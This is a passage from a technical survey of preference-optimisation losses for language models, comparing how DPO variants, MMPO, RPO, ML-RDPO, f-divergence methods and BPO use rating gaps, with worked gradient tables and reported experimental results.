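Another way to set a finite target is to keep the DPO loss and change the label. With many judges per pair, DPO's best policy gap is the log-odds of the fraction who chose y_w. A rating gap can stand in for the missing judges. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fraction should be p = σ(γg), where γ converts rating points into units of reward. The loss is then the average DPO loss over an imaginary panel in which a fraction p chose y_w and the rest chose y_l:

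**Soft-label loss = −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h).**

This is the cross-entropy between the target probability p and the model's probability σ(h). Its derivative with respect to h is σ(h) − p, which is zero at h = γg. With γ = 1, the soft-label loss and the squared loss are minimised at the same h for every pair, but their gradients elsewhere are very different. In the table, a positive number means the gradient step widens the policy gap, and a negative number means it narrows the gap.

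| Policy gap h | DPO, either pair | Soft label, close pair | Soft label, wide pair | Squared, close pair | Squared, wide pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.33 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.38 | −0.04 | −11 | −6 |

At the start of training, the wide pair's gradient is six times the close pair's under the squared loss and less than four times under the soft-label loss. The two losses differ more as the rating gap grows. A pair with g = 9 has an initial gradient of 18 under the squared loss, but no pair can start above 0.5 under the soft-label loss. A single badly mistaken rating can therefore distort training much more under the squared loss.

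The drawback of this protection is that the soft-label loss hardly penalises overshooting on wide pairs. Once the target probability is 0.95, the model can be at most 0.05 too confident, so the downward push never exceeds 0.05. For pairs with very large gaps, the loss is almost the same as DPO's, so it restrains the model mainly on near ties.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) introduced this loss as MMPO in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* and tuned γ on validation data. How much the ratings matter depends on γ. The paper's opening illustration assigns a target of 0.7 to a gap of 3 points and 0.95 to a gap of 9, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.3. At that setting, the targets for the example pairs are 0.54 and 0.71, and the initial gradients are only 0.04 and 0.21. At γ = 4.4, the largest value they plot, the gradients are 0.40 and almost 0.50, close to DPO's.

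Kim and colleagues saw their largest gains on data with many doubtful labels. They trained Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, on preferences derived from votes on Reddit posts, sampling evenly across score differences so that the data included many narrow wins. DPO lowered the model's score on MT-bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of ten, from 6.84 to 6.49, while MMPO raised it to 7.23. The difference was much smaller on UltraFeedback, whose ratings run from 1 to 10, where MMPO scored 7.53 and DPO 7.40. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise in human preferences explains the contrast. This fits how MMPO works, since its soft labels reduce the influence of narrow wins, whose labels are the most likely to be wrong.

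### Which way round the divergence in RPO runs

A few months before MMPO, Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). The report gives a practical reason for it: some rejected responses are only slightly worse than the preferred ones, and DPO makes the model "unlearn" them anyway. With p = σ(ηg) for the target probability and q = σ(h) for the model's, the loss is

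**RPO loss = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).**

This is a KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, with the target first and the model second. Splitting the logarithms gives the soft-label loss plus the term p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), and this term does not depend on the model. RPO therefore has the same gradients as MMPO with γ = η. Nvidia set η to 1, treating one point on its reward model's scale as one unit of reward.

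Later papers differ in how they order the divergence. Viano and colleagues put the model first. Sun and colleagues, who also work at Nvidia, keep the original order and call it the backward KL divergence. For prompts with several responses, they also define a "forward" version, but its printed formula is identical to the backward one, presumably by mistake.

The order changes the gradient. With the model first, the derivative with respect to h becomes (h − ηg) · q(1 − q). The initial gradients at η = 1 are 0.125 and 0.75 for the example pairs, instead of 0.12 and 0.45. The factor q(1 − q) also shrinks towards zero whenever the model is very confident, even if it is wrong. If the wide pair reached h = −6, the gradient pushing h back up would have size 0.95 under the original RPO, but only 0.02 under the reversed version.

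Viano and colleagues report that RPO is difficult to tune because its loss is not smooth. Nvidia's formula is smooth, since its gradient σ(h) − p changes by at most 0.25 per unit of h. If their experiments used the reversed formula, their RPO results are for a different loss from Nvidia's.

### One scheme for several losses

Sun and colleagues generalise RPO to losses that measure the distance between the policy gap and a target, and different choices of distance and target recover many existing methods. DPO uses the KL distance and an infinite target, which makes p = 1, so the second half of the RPO formula vanishes and the first half becomes −log σ(h). Conservative DPO, which assumes that each label is correct with a fixed probability c, uses the same distance with the target log(c/(1 − c)). The table adds Ratings IPO and MMPO to their list and gives the initial gradients for η = γ = β/β₁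 = 1.

| Method | Distance | Target for h | Close pair | Wide pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conservative DPO, c = 0.9 | KL | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MMPO and RPO | KL | g | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| IPO | squared | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Distilled DPO | squared | g | 1 | 6 |
| Ratings IPO | squared | g + ½ | 2 | 7 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, so the ratio between the last two columns is more informative than the size of the numbers. For example, Sun and colleagues include a factor of ½ in the squared distance, which would halve all the gradients in the last three rows.

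Margin losses such as ODPO and RDPO do not fit the scheme as it stands because they shift h before comparing it with an infinite target. Sun and colleagues therefore include SimPO, a DPO variant with a fixed margin, only when that margin is zero.

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the KL distance worked better than the squared distance. They trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on pairs scored by a strong reward model, then used the same reward model to compare each trained model with its starting model. The smaller model won 69.1% of comparisons when trained with the KL distance and 63.3% with the squared distance. For the larger model, the win rates were 78.7% and 72.1%. In online training, several runs with the squared distance collapsed partway through, while all the runs with the KL distance stayed stable. The squared loss's unbounded gradients could explain the collapses,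 but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

### Labels and ratings as joint evidence

RDPO and Ratings IPO add the ratings to the reward. In ML-RDPO (ML stands for maximum likelihood), Viano and colleagues instead treat the label and the rating gap as two noisy measurements of the same difference in reward.

1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the recorded label is σ(h).
2. The rating gap is assumed to follow a normal distribution with mean h and variance V, so its probability density is proportional to e^(−(g − h)²/2V).
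3. If the errors in the label and in the rating gap are independent, the probability of seeing both is the product of these two expressions.
4. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum.

**ML-RDPO loss = −log σ(h) + (g − h)² / 2V.**

The ML-RDPO loss adds the DPO loss, which comes from the label, to the Distilled DPO loss, which comes from the rating gap and has a weight of 1/2V. When V is small, the ratings are precise and get more weight. ML-RDPO also avoids the double counting in RDPO. If the ratings are accurate and many judges label each pair, both terms are lowest at h = g, so their sum is too.

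Viano and colleagues set V to 1/100 in their main experiments. At the start of training, the gradient of the rating term is g/V, which is 50 for the close pair and 300 for the wide pair, while the gradient of the label term is 0.5 for both. The label also shifts the minimum of the loss only slightly from g, to h = g + V · σ(−h), which is 0.504 for the close pair and 3.0005 for the wide one.

These figures assume that training used UltraFeedback's ratings on their original scale. Viano and colleagues mention no rescaling in their account of the experiments. Even if they had compressed the scale from 1–10 to 0–1, the initial gradients of the rating term would be about 6 and 33, still far above 0.5. The initial gradients of the two terms would be equal only for a gap of 0.005, so the label term can have had little influence on pairs that have ratings.

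The chosen variance is also hard to take literally, because it implies that rating gaps are typically accurate to a tenth of a point. Viano and colleagues chose it without measuring it, by trying five values on Zephyr-7B, an open model, and keeping the one with the best win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The win rate was 17.7% at V = 1/10, 23.5% at V = 1/100 and 19.6% at V = 1/200, with standard errors of about 1.4 points. The independence assumption also fails wherever a data set derives its labels from the ratings, since the label then adds no information, but this error is mostly harmless when V is so small.

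ML-RDPO performed clearly better than Distilled DPO in the same experiments, which is odd if the two losses are nearly the same. The training settings may explain the difference. Viano and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for ML-RDPO but 10⁻⁷ for Distilled DPO, which needed the lower rate to give good results. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence that adding the labels helped.

The label term is more clearly useful when some pairs have no ratings. ML-RDPO can train on those pairs with the label term alone, whereas RDPO needs an estimate of each missing gap. When Viano and colleagues removed half of the ratings, ML-RDPO still outperformed DPO on Mistral-7B. But a pair with only a label has an initial gradient of 0.5, compared with 50 or 300 for the two rated examples, so the unrated pairs probably contributed little.

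### Using each response's own rating

All of these losses use only the rating gap, which leaves out how good the responses are overall. Viano and colleagues leave the full use of individual ratings as an open question. The obstacle is the normalising constant Z(x). Gao and colleagues begin their derivation with a loss for a single response, which in the notation used here is

(β log u + β log Z(x) − s)²,

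where s is the response's own rating. Because Z(x) is incomputable in practice, they move to pairs, as DPO does, and the overall quality of the responses cancels along with it. Adding more responses per prompt does not bring it back. Sun and colleagues extend their scheme to four responses, but they still compare each response only with the others.

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO, 2025) makes Z(x) computable by changing the reward. It replaces each rating with a quantile t, the share of the reference model's own responses to the prompt that receive a lower rating. By construction, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for responses from the reference model, apart from ties. The normalising constant is then the average of e^(t/β) over that interval:

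Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

Z is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so the target for the implicit reward β log u is t − 0.77. Suppose that ratings of 9 and 8 correspond to quantiles of 0.95 and 0.85, and ratings of 3 and 2 to quantiles of 0.10 and 0.05. The targets are then 0.18 and 0.08 for the good pair, and −0.67 and −0.72 for the poor pair. Training therefore raises the probability of both good responses and lowers that of both poor ones. A loss based on g alone can't be relied on to do this.

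A developer must sample and rate several responses from the reference model for each prompt to estimate the quantiles. The quantiles also discard the size of the rating gap. If most of the reference model's responses to a prompt score between 7.5 and 8, the close pair can differ more in quantile than the wide pair does on another prompt.

Proximalized preference optimisation (2025) starts from the DPO loss instead, which splits exactly into two parts:

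−log σ(h) = −h/2 + ½[−log σ(h) − log σ(−h)].

Only the term −h/2 depends on which response the judge preferred. Since h is the difference between two implicit rewards, this term splits into one contribution from each response, and a developer can weight each contribution by that response's rating. The bracketed term is the same whichever response won, and it keeps h near zero. In ordinary DPO, it compares only the two responses in the pair, which allows likelihood displacement. The method extends the comparison to responses outside the pair, which ties the probability of each rated response to that of everything else the model could write.

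Noise contrastive alignment, a 2024 method that uses ratings, keeps the probability of the preferred response from falling. Viano and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because a preferred response with a low rating may be one the model should produce less often.

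## How f-divergences generalise these losses

In nearly all the losses so far, the policy gap h is a difference of logarithms, β log u_w − β log u_l. The logarithm comes from the KL penalty in the reward objective. With a different penalty, the implicit reward is a different function of the probability ratio, so matching the same rating gap requires a different change in the model. Most of the proposed replacements come from the f-divergences, the family that includes the KL divergence.

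Papers on preference optimisation use f-divergences for three purposes, under names that are easy to confuse. f-DPO replaces the KL penalty with an f-divergence. f-PO uses one to measure how far the model is from a target distribution. Other methods, including f-RPO, use one to estimate how much preferred responses differ from rejected ones.

### Definition and main examples

An f-divergence starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0, called the generator. The divergence between the trained model and the reference model is the average of f(u) over responses from the reference model:

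D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · f(u), where u = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

The average of u is always 1, because the probabilities under π sum to 1. Since f is convex, the average of f(u) is at least f(1), which is 0, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero when the two models agree.

The derivative f′(u) is the rate at which the penalty grows as a response gains probability. The table lists the generators that Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compare in *Beyond Reverse KL*, which introduced f-DPO. In this literature, "reverse KL" is the usual penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref), and "forward KL" is KL(π_ref ‖ π). The last column gives the probability that the best model assigns to the poorer response when β = 0.1, using the earlier prompt with two equally likely responses and rewards of 1 and 0.

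| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | f′(u) as u → 0 | Poorer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ | 0.005% |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −∞ | 4.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | 0.002% |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α) / (α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −∞ | 1.5% (α = ½) |
| χ² | ½(u − 1)² | u − 1 | −1 | 0 |

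Forward KL leaves the poorer response the most probability because −log u grows without limit as u approaches zero, so the penalty for dropping a response altogether would be infinite. Wang and colleagues wanted this kind of behaviour because training under reverse KL tends to make a model's answers less varied. The α-divergences lie between the two, with reverse KL as the limit at α = 0 and forward KL as the limit at α = 1.

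Adding a multiple of u − 1 to a generator leaves the divergence unchanged, because the average of u − 1 is zero. It only adds a constant to the derivative. The "+ 1" in the first row is such a constant, so it cancels in every comparison of two responses.

### Replacing the KL penalty

The derivation of f-DPO follows that of DPO, but it has to treat the limits on probabilities more carefully.

1. The objective is to maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D_f(π ‖ π_ref), where the probabilities must sum to 1 and none may be negative.
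2. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, a number that expresses how strongly the constraint binds. Call the one for the sum λ, and the one that keeps the probability of response y from falling below zero μ(y). At the optimum, r(x, y) = β f′(u) + λ − μ(y).
3. The multiplier μ(y) is zero for any response with a positive probability. If the best model gives every response some probability, all these terms vanish and r(x, y) = β f′(u) + λ.
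4. The remaining multiplier λ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses: r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l).

The derivative f′ therefore takes the place of the logarithm as the link function φ. The policy gap becomes

h = βφ(u_w) − βφ(u_l), with φ = f′,

and the f-DPO loss is −log σ(h) as before.

Wang and colleagues first try a more direct route, dividing the probabilities by a normalising constant Z(x), as in the DPO derivation. This puts the constant inside f′, as f′(Z(x) · u). It cancels for the KL divergence, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, but not for the other divergences. For those, dividing by a constant also does not solve the constrained problem. The correct solution subtracts λ from the reward before inverting f′.

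### Why f′ must be infinite at zero

Step 3 fails if the best model gives some response a probability of exactly zero, because the multiplier μ(y) for that response can then be positive. The multiplier differs between responses, so it does not cancel, and the model's probabilities do not determine its value.

Under χ², this happens easily. In the example with two equally likely responses, β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, step 4 would require u₁ − u₂ = 10. But the two ratios must add up to 2, so their difference cannot exceed 2. The best model therefore gives the poorer response zero probability. The formula then gives a reward difference of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, although the true difference is 1. It would give 0.2 for any true difference above 0.2.

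The value of f′ near zero determines whether a response can end up with zero probability. Raising a response's probability from zero lowers the penalty at an initial rate of −β f′(0). Under χ² this rate is only β, so a response with a low enough reward gets no probability. Under the KL divergence the rate is infinite, so every response keeps some probability, however low its reward.

Wang and colleagues require f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero. Total variation, ½|u − 1|, does not qualify because its derivative takes only the values ½ and −½ and so is not invertible. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a smooth f whose derivative has a limit at zero, the derivation works if and only if that limit is −∞. The function f does not have to be convex.

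### Adding KL to χ²

χ² is attractive despite this problem because it penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does, which brings a stronger theoretical guarantee against overfitting to an inaccurate reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep that advantage by using the sum of the two penalties. The generator is ½(u − 1)² + u log u, and its derivative is

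**φ(u) = u + log u.**

For small u, the logarithm dominates and goes to −∞ as u approaches 0, so the derivation holds. For large u, the linear term dominates. The resulting method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO with this link function. The KL part is needed only for its behaviour at zero, and Huang and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds with any smaller positive weight on it.

If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the best model under the KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about e^(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. Under either penalty, a probability can fall to no less than about e^(−R/β) times its original value.

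χPO also clips h to the range from −2R to 2R. The loss is flat outside this range, so a pair whose policy gap has passed 2R stops contributing to training, whereas in DPO its gradient only fades.

### Adding the rating gap

The rating gap g enters f-DPO in the same way as it enters DPO. In RDPO, Viano and colleagues add the rating s(x, y) to the reward with weight β/β₁. With a general penalty, the condition at the optimum becomes

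r(x, y) + (β/β₁) · s(x, y) = βφ(u) + λ,

and the difference between two responses gives

**RDPO loss for any φ = −log σ(βφ(u_w) − βφ(u_l) − (β/β₁)g).**

ML-RDPO, which treats the label and the rating gap as two noisy measurements of the same difference in reward, carries over just as directly. With h = βφ(u_w) − βφ(u_l), it is

**ML-RDPO loss for any φ = −log σ(h) + (g − h)² / 2V.**

The same substitution should work in Distilled DPO, MMPO and RPO, which also depend on the model only through h and treat h as a difference in reward. It would be harder to justify in MaPPO, where λ would not cancel.

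Viano and colleagues use these general forms mainly for proofs, with φ(u) = u + log u. Their reported experiments use the logarithm because they found that adding χ² can make training numerically unstable. This may be partly because responses are long. If each of 200 tokens becomes 20% more probable, u is about 7 × 10¹⁵. Its logarithm is only about 36, but u + log u is still about 7 × 10¹⁵. Although the general-φ losses are clearly derived, they therefore have no published benchmark results with rating gaps.

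### How far the probabilities must move

The link function determines how a rating gap translates into probabilities. If a rating point is worth one unit of reward, the policy gap should be 0.5 for the close pair and 3 for the wide pair. These are the targets in Distilled DPO and the thresholds in RDPO at β/β₁ = 1. With β = 0.1, the difference φ(u_w) − φ(u_l) must then be 5 for the close pair and 30 for the wide pair.

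In the first case, the rejected response's ratio stays at 1, so all the change comes from the preferred response. With the logarithm, the wide pair requires log u_w = 30, so the preferred response must become e³⁰ ≈ 10¹³ times as probable as under the reference model. With φ(u) = u + log u, the pair requires u_w + log u_w = 31, so u_w is about 28. Over 200 tokens, this is an average increase of 1.7% per token, compared with 16% for the logarithm.

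With forward KL, raising the preferred response's probability is not enough on its own. The link −1/u is −1 at u = 1 and can rise only to 0, so the preferred response can add at most β = 0.1 to the policy gap. The rest has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. If the preferred response stays at u = 1, then 1/u_l − 1 must equal 30, so the rejected response must fall to 1/31 of its original probability.

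| Link φ(u) | u_w for close pair, u_l = 1 | u_w for wide pair, u_l = 1 | u_l for close pair, u_w = 1 | u_l for wide pair, u_w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log u (DPO) | 148 | 10¹³ | 1/148 | 10⁻¹³ |
| u + log u (χPO) | 4.5 | 28 | 1/56 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| −1/u (forward KL) | impossible | impossible | 1/6 | 1/31 |
| 2 − 2/√u (α = ½) | impossible | impossible | 1/12 | 1/256 |
| log(2u/(1 + u)) (Jensen–Shannon) | impossible | impossible | 1/296 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

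Each further rating point multiplies the preferred response's ratio by e¹⁰, about 22,000, with the logarithm, but adds only a little under 10 to it with u + log u. The wide pair's gap is six times the close pair's, and with u + log u its ratio is also about six times as large. This makes it much easier to treat a rating-based target as a value the model should actually reach. But the rejected response's ratio would still have to fall by a factor of trillions if it had to produce the whole gap alone.

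Forward KL is a poor match for wide rating gaps between acceptable answers. The rejected response in the wide pair has a rating of 6 and may be usable, but any loss that requires h = 3 with this link must push that response's ratio below 1/30, however much the preferred response's ratio rises.

The link also changes the balance of each training step. In DPO, a step raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) with equal weight. f-DPO gives each response an additional weight of u · φ′(u), which is 1/u for forward KL and 1 + u for χPO. If the preferred response's ratio is still 1 and the rejected one's has fallen to 0.1, the downward push is ten times as strong as the upward one under forward KL, while under χPO the upward push is nearly twice as strong (2 against 1.1).

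At the start of training, when u = 1, the weight is 2 for χPO, 1 for DPO and forward KL, and ½ for Jensen–Shannon. Runs with the same β therefore start with different effective strengths, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the divergence's shape.

### Whether the choice of f can prevent likelihood displacement

With the logarithm, h depends only on the quotient u_w / u_l, so both responses can become less probable while h stays the same. With the link u + log u, reducing both ratios by the same factor lowers h substantially when the ratios are large. If u_w = 28 and u_l = 1, halving both lowers h from 3 to 1.7. When the ratios are below 1, however, the linear term is small and the link behaves like the logarithm. With u_w = 0.28 and u_l = 0.01, h is 0.36, close to the 0.33 that DPO would give. The χ² term therefore does little to raise the probability of a preferred response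 that has already lost most of it.

Pipano and colleagues look for a general rule about which generators resist displacement. They show that the f-DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the data set. Some response outside the data set very likely has a reward at least as high as those inside it. If so, the best model under the weaker objective has u ≤ c for every response in the data set, where c ≤ 1 is the point at which f is smallest. For u log u, c is 1/e, so every response in the data set, including the preferred ones, would fall to 37% of its original probability or less. They conclude that f should have its minimum at 1 or above.

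This rule depends on how one writes the generator. The function u log u − u + 1 differs from u log u only by a multiple of u − 1, so it has the same divergence and gives exactly the DPO loss, but its minimum is at u = 1. DPO therefore satisfies the rule with one generator and fails it with the other, so the position of the minimum cannot explain why displacement occurs in DPO.

The specific loss they propose, SquaredPO, is still of interest. It uses the non-convex generator ½(log u)², which gives the link

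φ(u) = (log u) / u.

Dividing by u makes the link much steeper when a preferred response loses probability, so training pushes that probability back up more strongly. In the SquaredPO experiments, preferred responses lost less probability than under DPO. The link peaks at 1/e when u = e (about 2.7), so at β = 0.1 the preferred response can add at most 0.04 to the policy gap. If its ratio rises above e, the link falls and training pushes the ratio back down. Matching a wide rating gap would again depend on the rejected response, whose ratio would need to fall to about 1/12 for h = 3. SquaredPO uses only labels, and its link looks ill suited to rating gaps unless β is much larger.

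### Measuring misfit to a target distribution

In f-DPO, the choice of f changes which model is optimal. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the optimal model from the original KL-penalised objective as a fixed target and uses an f-divergence to measure how far the trained model is from it. If the model could match the target exactly, every f would lead to the same result, but the choice matters because real models fit imperfectly and training stops early.

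Computing this divergence over all possible responses would again require the normalising constant Z(x). Han and colleagues therefore compare the two distributions only on the responses available for each prompt. For a pair, both reduce to yes-or-no distributions. The target probability that y_w wins is p = σ(g), with the rating gap in units of reward, and the model's probability is q = σ(h), with the usual logarithmic link. The loss is

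**f-PO loss = p · f(q/p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − q)/(1 − p)).**

It has its minimum at q = p, which means h = g. f-PO with ratings is therefore a gap-matching loss, and two of its members are already familiar:

- With f(u) = −log u, the loss is Nvidia's RPO with η = 1.
- With f(u) = u log u, the two distributions change places, which gives the reversed version of RPO that some later papers print. Han and colleagues identify the label-only form of this loss with an earlier method called EXO.

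The names of the KL divergences are easy to confuse because Han and colleagues call −log u "reverse KL" and u log u "KL", the opposite of the convention in the f-DPO literature. DPO corresponds to u log u when f defines the penalty, but to −log u when f measures the misfit.

The generator affects how much more weight a wide gap receives. The derivative of the f-PO loss with respect to h is

q(1 − q) · [f′(q/p) − f′((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

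At the start of training, q = ½ for every pair. An α-divergence with α = 0.1, the setting that worked best in a test by Han and colleagues, gives gradients of size 0.12 for the close pair and 0.69 for the wide pair. For the wide pair, RPO gives 0.45 and the reversed version gives 0.75. The choice of generator hardly affects the close pair, because all these generators have the same curvature near u = 1 and the model starts close to that pair's target.

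If a data set has no ratings, Han and colleagues replace p with 1 − ε for every pair, where ε is a small constant. With −log u, this gives conservative DPO, which has the same target for both example pairs and approaches ordinary DPO as ε goes to zero.

Researchers have tested this use of f-divergences with rating gaps more than the other two. Besides the results for RPO and MMPO, Han and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on either preference labels or responses scored by a reward model. GPT-4 compared the trained model's outputs with the preferred responses in the original data. On dialogue, f-PO won 56.0% of comparisons after training on labels and 63.5% after training on scores. On summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 61.5% and 60.0%. The scored responses were new samples from the supervised model, so the runs differed in training text as well as in the use of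 scores. Ratings may have helped, but these results cannot separate their effect from that of the new text. For their main benchmark results on larger models, Han and colleagues used the label-only version with SimPO's fixed margin.

### Estimating the divergence between preferred and rejected responses

The third use treats the preferred responses in a data set as samples from one distribution, D⁺, and the rejected responses as samples from another, D⁻, without a target model. The model learns to tell the two distributions apart as training estimates the f-divergence between them. Haldar and other researchers introduced this approach in 2025, and *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) summarises it.

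The method relies on a standard formula that turns a divergence into a maximisation problem:

D_f(D⁺ ‖ D⁻) = max over T of { E₊[T] − E₋[f\*(T)] }.

Here T is any function that scores each response, E₊ and E₋ are averages over preferred and rejected responses, and f\*(t) is the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. If T is an increasing function of the implicit reward β log u, training the language model amounts to searching for the best T. The loss is the negative of the expression in braces, and its lowest possible value is −D_f(D⁺ ‖ D⁻).

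For total variation, the loss for one preferred and one rejected response is

½[σ(β log u_l) − σ(β log u_w)].

The two responses appear in separate terms, so they do not need to come from the same pair or answer the same prompt. This suits data in which people mark single responses as good or bad. Because the terms are separate, the loss also has no policy gap to compare with a rating gap. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to each implicit reward has size ⅛ in both the close pair and the wide pair.

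Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, list three existing methods as special cases. KTO corresponds to total variation, and KLDO to the KL divergence. BCO, which trains a classifier to separate good responses from bad ones, corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The choice of f determines how much information about preference strength the fitted model retains. Let R be the number of times more common a response is in D⁺ than in D⁻. The best score is T = f′(R). With the functions T that Haldar and colleagues use, the best implicit reward is log R for Jensen–Shannon and log R + 1 for KL, so a response with R = 3 gets a higher reward than one with R = 2. For total variation, f′(R) depends only on whether R is above or below 1, so the best implicit reward is infinitely positive above 1 and infinitely negative below it. If each response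 appears only once in the data set, R is either infinite or zero, and any information about strength has to come from similarities between responses.

### Ranks and rewards in place of rating gaps

f-RPO, the method that Haldar, Xing and Song propose, extends this approach to ranked lists. For k responses ranked from best to worst, it chooses a preferred rank i with a probability proportional to k − i, and then a lower rank j with a probability proportional to j − i. With two responses, only one comparison is possible, and the method reduces to the unranked loss.

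These weights depend on distance in rank, not on the rating gap. Suppose one prompt has five responses rated 9, 8, 7.5, 6 and 5. The comparison of 9 with 6 spans three ranks and has a weight of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, while the comparison of 8 with 7.5 has a weight of 0.05. If the responses rated 8 and 7.5 had been rated 4 and 3, the response rated 6 would be in second place. The weight of its comparison with the best response would drop to 0.04, although the gap would still be 3.

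The weights do not strictly follow rank distance either. Comparing fourth place with fifth has a weight of 0.10, while comparing first with third has a weight of 0.08, because fifth is the only rank below fourth.

Each response can occur on both sides of the loss, so its net weight is its total weight as a preferred response minus its total weight as a lower-ranked one. From first place to fifth, the net weights are 0.40, 0.26, 0.07, −0.19 and −0.54. With total variation, training therefore begins by raising the first three responses and lowering the last two. A pairwise loss on only the second and third responses would lower the third.

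In the f-RPO experiments, a reward model scored five responses to each prompt. Haldar, Xing and Song used the scores to rank the responses and to discard lists in which neighbouring scores were too close, but the loss used only the ranks.

*f-GRPO & Beyond* uses the size of the reward to weight individual responses in the loss. Its method, f-GRPO, samples a group of responses from the current model and splits them at the group's average reward. Responses above the average stand in for D⁺ and those below it for D⁻. Each response has a weight that depends on its reward and on how likely the model was to produce it. A second factor measures how many standard deviations the response's reward is from the average.

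In a group of two, the second factor has the same size for any rating gap, because the standard deviation grows with the gap. The first factor still depends on g. If the model was equally likely to write either response, the first factor equals σ(g), which is 0.62 for the close pair and 0.95 for the wide pair, the same as the starting weights in RDPO at β/β₁ = 1. But the log-probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by tens, and then a rating gap of 3 would have little influence. f-GRPO thus uses scalar rewards without fitting h to a rating gap. A hybrid, f-HAL, adds the label-based loss to f-GRPO, also without a term for g.

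### Convex losses and Bregman divergences

Two other families also generalise DPO through a convex function, but neither is built from an f-divergence of the policy.

The first is generalised preference optimisation (GPO), which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2024. It keeps the logarithmic link and replaces the outer function, so the loss is ℓ(h) for some convex function ℓ. Choosing ℓ(h) = −log σ(h) gives DPO, and a squared function gives IPO. In GPO, ℓ acts on the policy gap, whereas in f-DPO the generator acts on the probability ratio, so a developer could combine any ℓ with any φ. Han and colleagues object that GPO offers little theoretical guidance for choosing ℓ.

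Rating gaps enter this family as a shift in the argument of ℓ. RDPO and Ratings IPO both have the form ℓ(h − (β/β₁)g), where ℓ is the logistic loss for RDPO and the squared loss for Ratings IPO. The result is a margin loss if ℓ keeps falling as its argument grows, and a gap-matching loss if ℓ turns upwards.

Bregman preference optimisation (BPO) comes from Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. Its starting point is the odds that judges prefer the rejected response, P(y_l beats y_w) / P(y_w beats y_l). The model's estimate of these odds is R_θ = e^(−h). BPO measures the difference between the true odds and the estimate with a Bregman divergence, which takes a convex function F and computes the error of its straight-line approximation:

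B(a, b) = F(a) − F(b) − F′(b) · (a − b).

The true odds a are unknown, but Kim, Bae and colleagues show that their contribution can be estimated from labelled pairs. Up to a constant, the average divergence equals the average of

**BPO loss = F′(R_θ) · R_θ − F(R_θ) − F′(1/R_θ).**

One choice of F turns this into log(1 + e^(−h)), the DPO loss. Given enough labels per pair and a flexible enough model, every valid F leads to the same best model as DPO. This does not hold for f-DPO, because its penalty changes the target. It holds fully for f-PO only if one can compute the reward and the normalising constant over all responses.

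With one label per pair, the observed odds are zero and the best policy gap is infinite for every F, as in DPO. However, the gradients for different choices of F can behave quite differently as the gap grows. One standard choice, F(R) = R log R − R, gives the loss e^(−h) − h. Its gradient with respect to h has size 1 + e^(−h), which never falls below 1, so even a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin still produces a strong gradient. Kim, Bae and colleagues therefore add a scaling that controls the gradient's size.

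BPO uses only labels, but ratings could supply the true odds it lacks for each pair. If a rating point is worth one unit of reward, these odds are e^(−g), or 0.61 for the close pair and 0.05 for the wide pair. Putting them directly into B(a, b) would give another group of gap-matching losses, each with its minimum at h = g. Kim, Bae and colleagues did not try this.

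## What the mathematical proofs show about rating gaps

The derivations of these losses explain their form but do not show how well a trained model will perform. Several papers prove results about performance, covering whether preference labels contain enough information to pick the best model, how many pairs a method needs, and whether a low loss guarantees that the model ranks responses correctly.

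### Trade-offs that labels cannot settle

Training rarely improves a model on every prompt. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start. A training method therefore involves trade-offs between prompts, even if the developer didn't intend them.

Whitfill and Slocum's main theorem concerns a developer who has preferences over whole models but can choose only from a feasible set, the models that training can reach. They prove that no algorithm can always select the developer's most preferred feasible model using only data on which response in each pair is better. This holds for any number of pairs, even when the data contain no errors.

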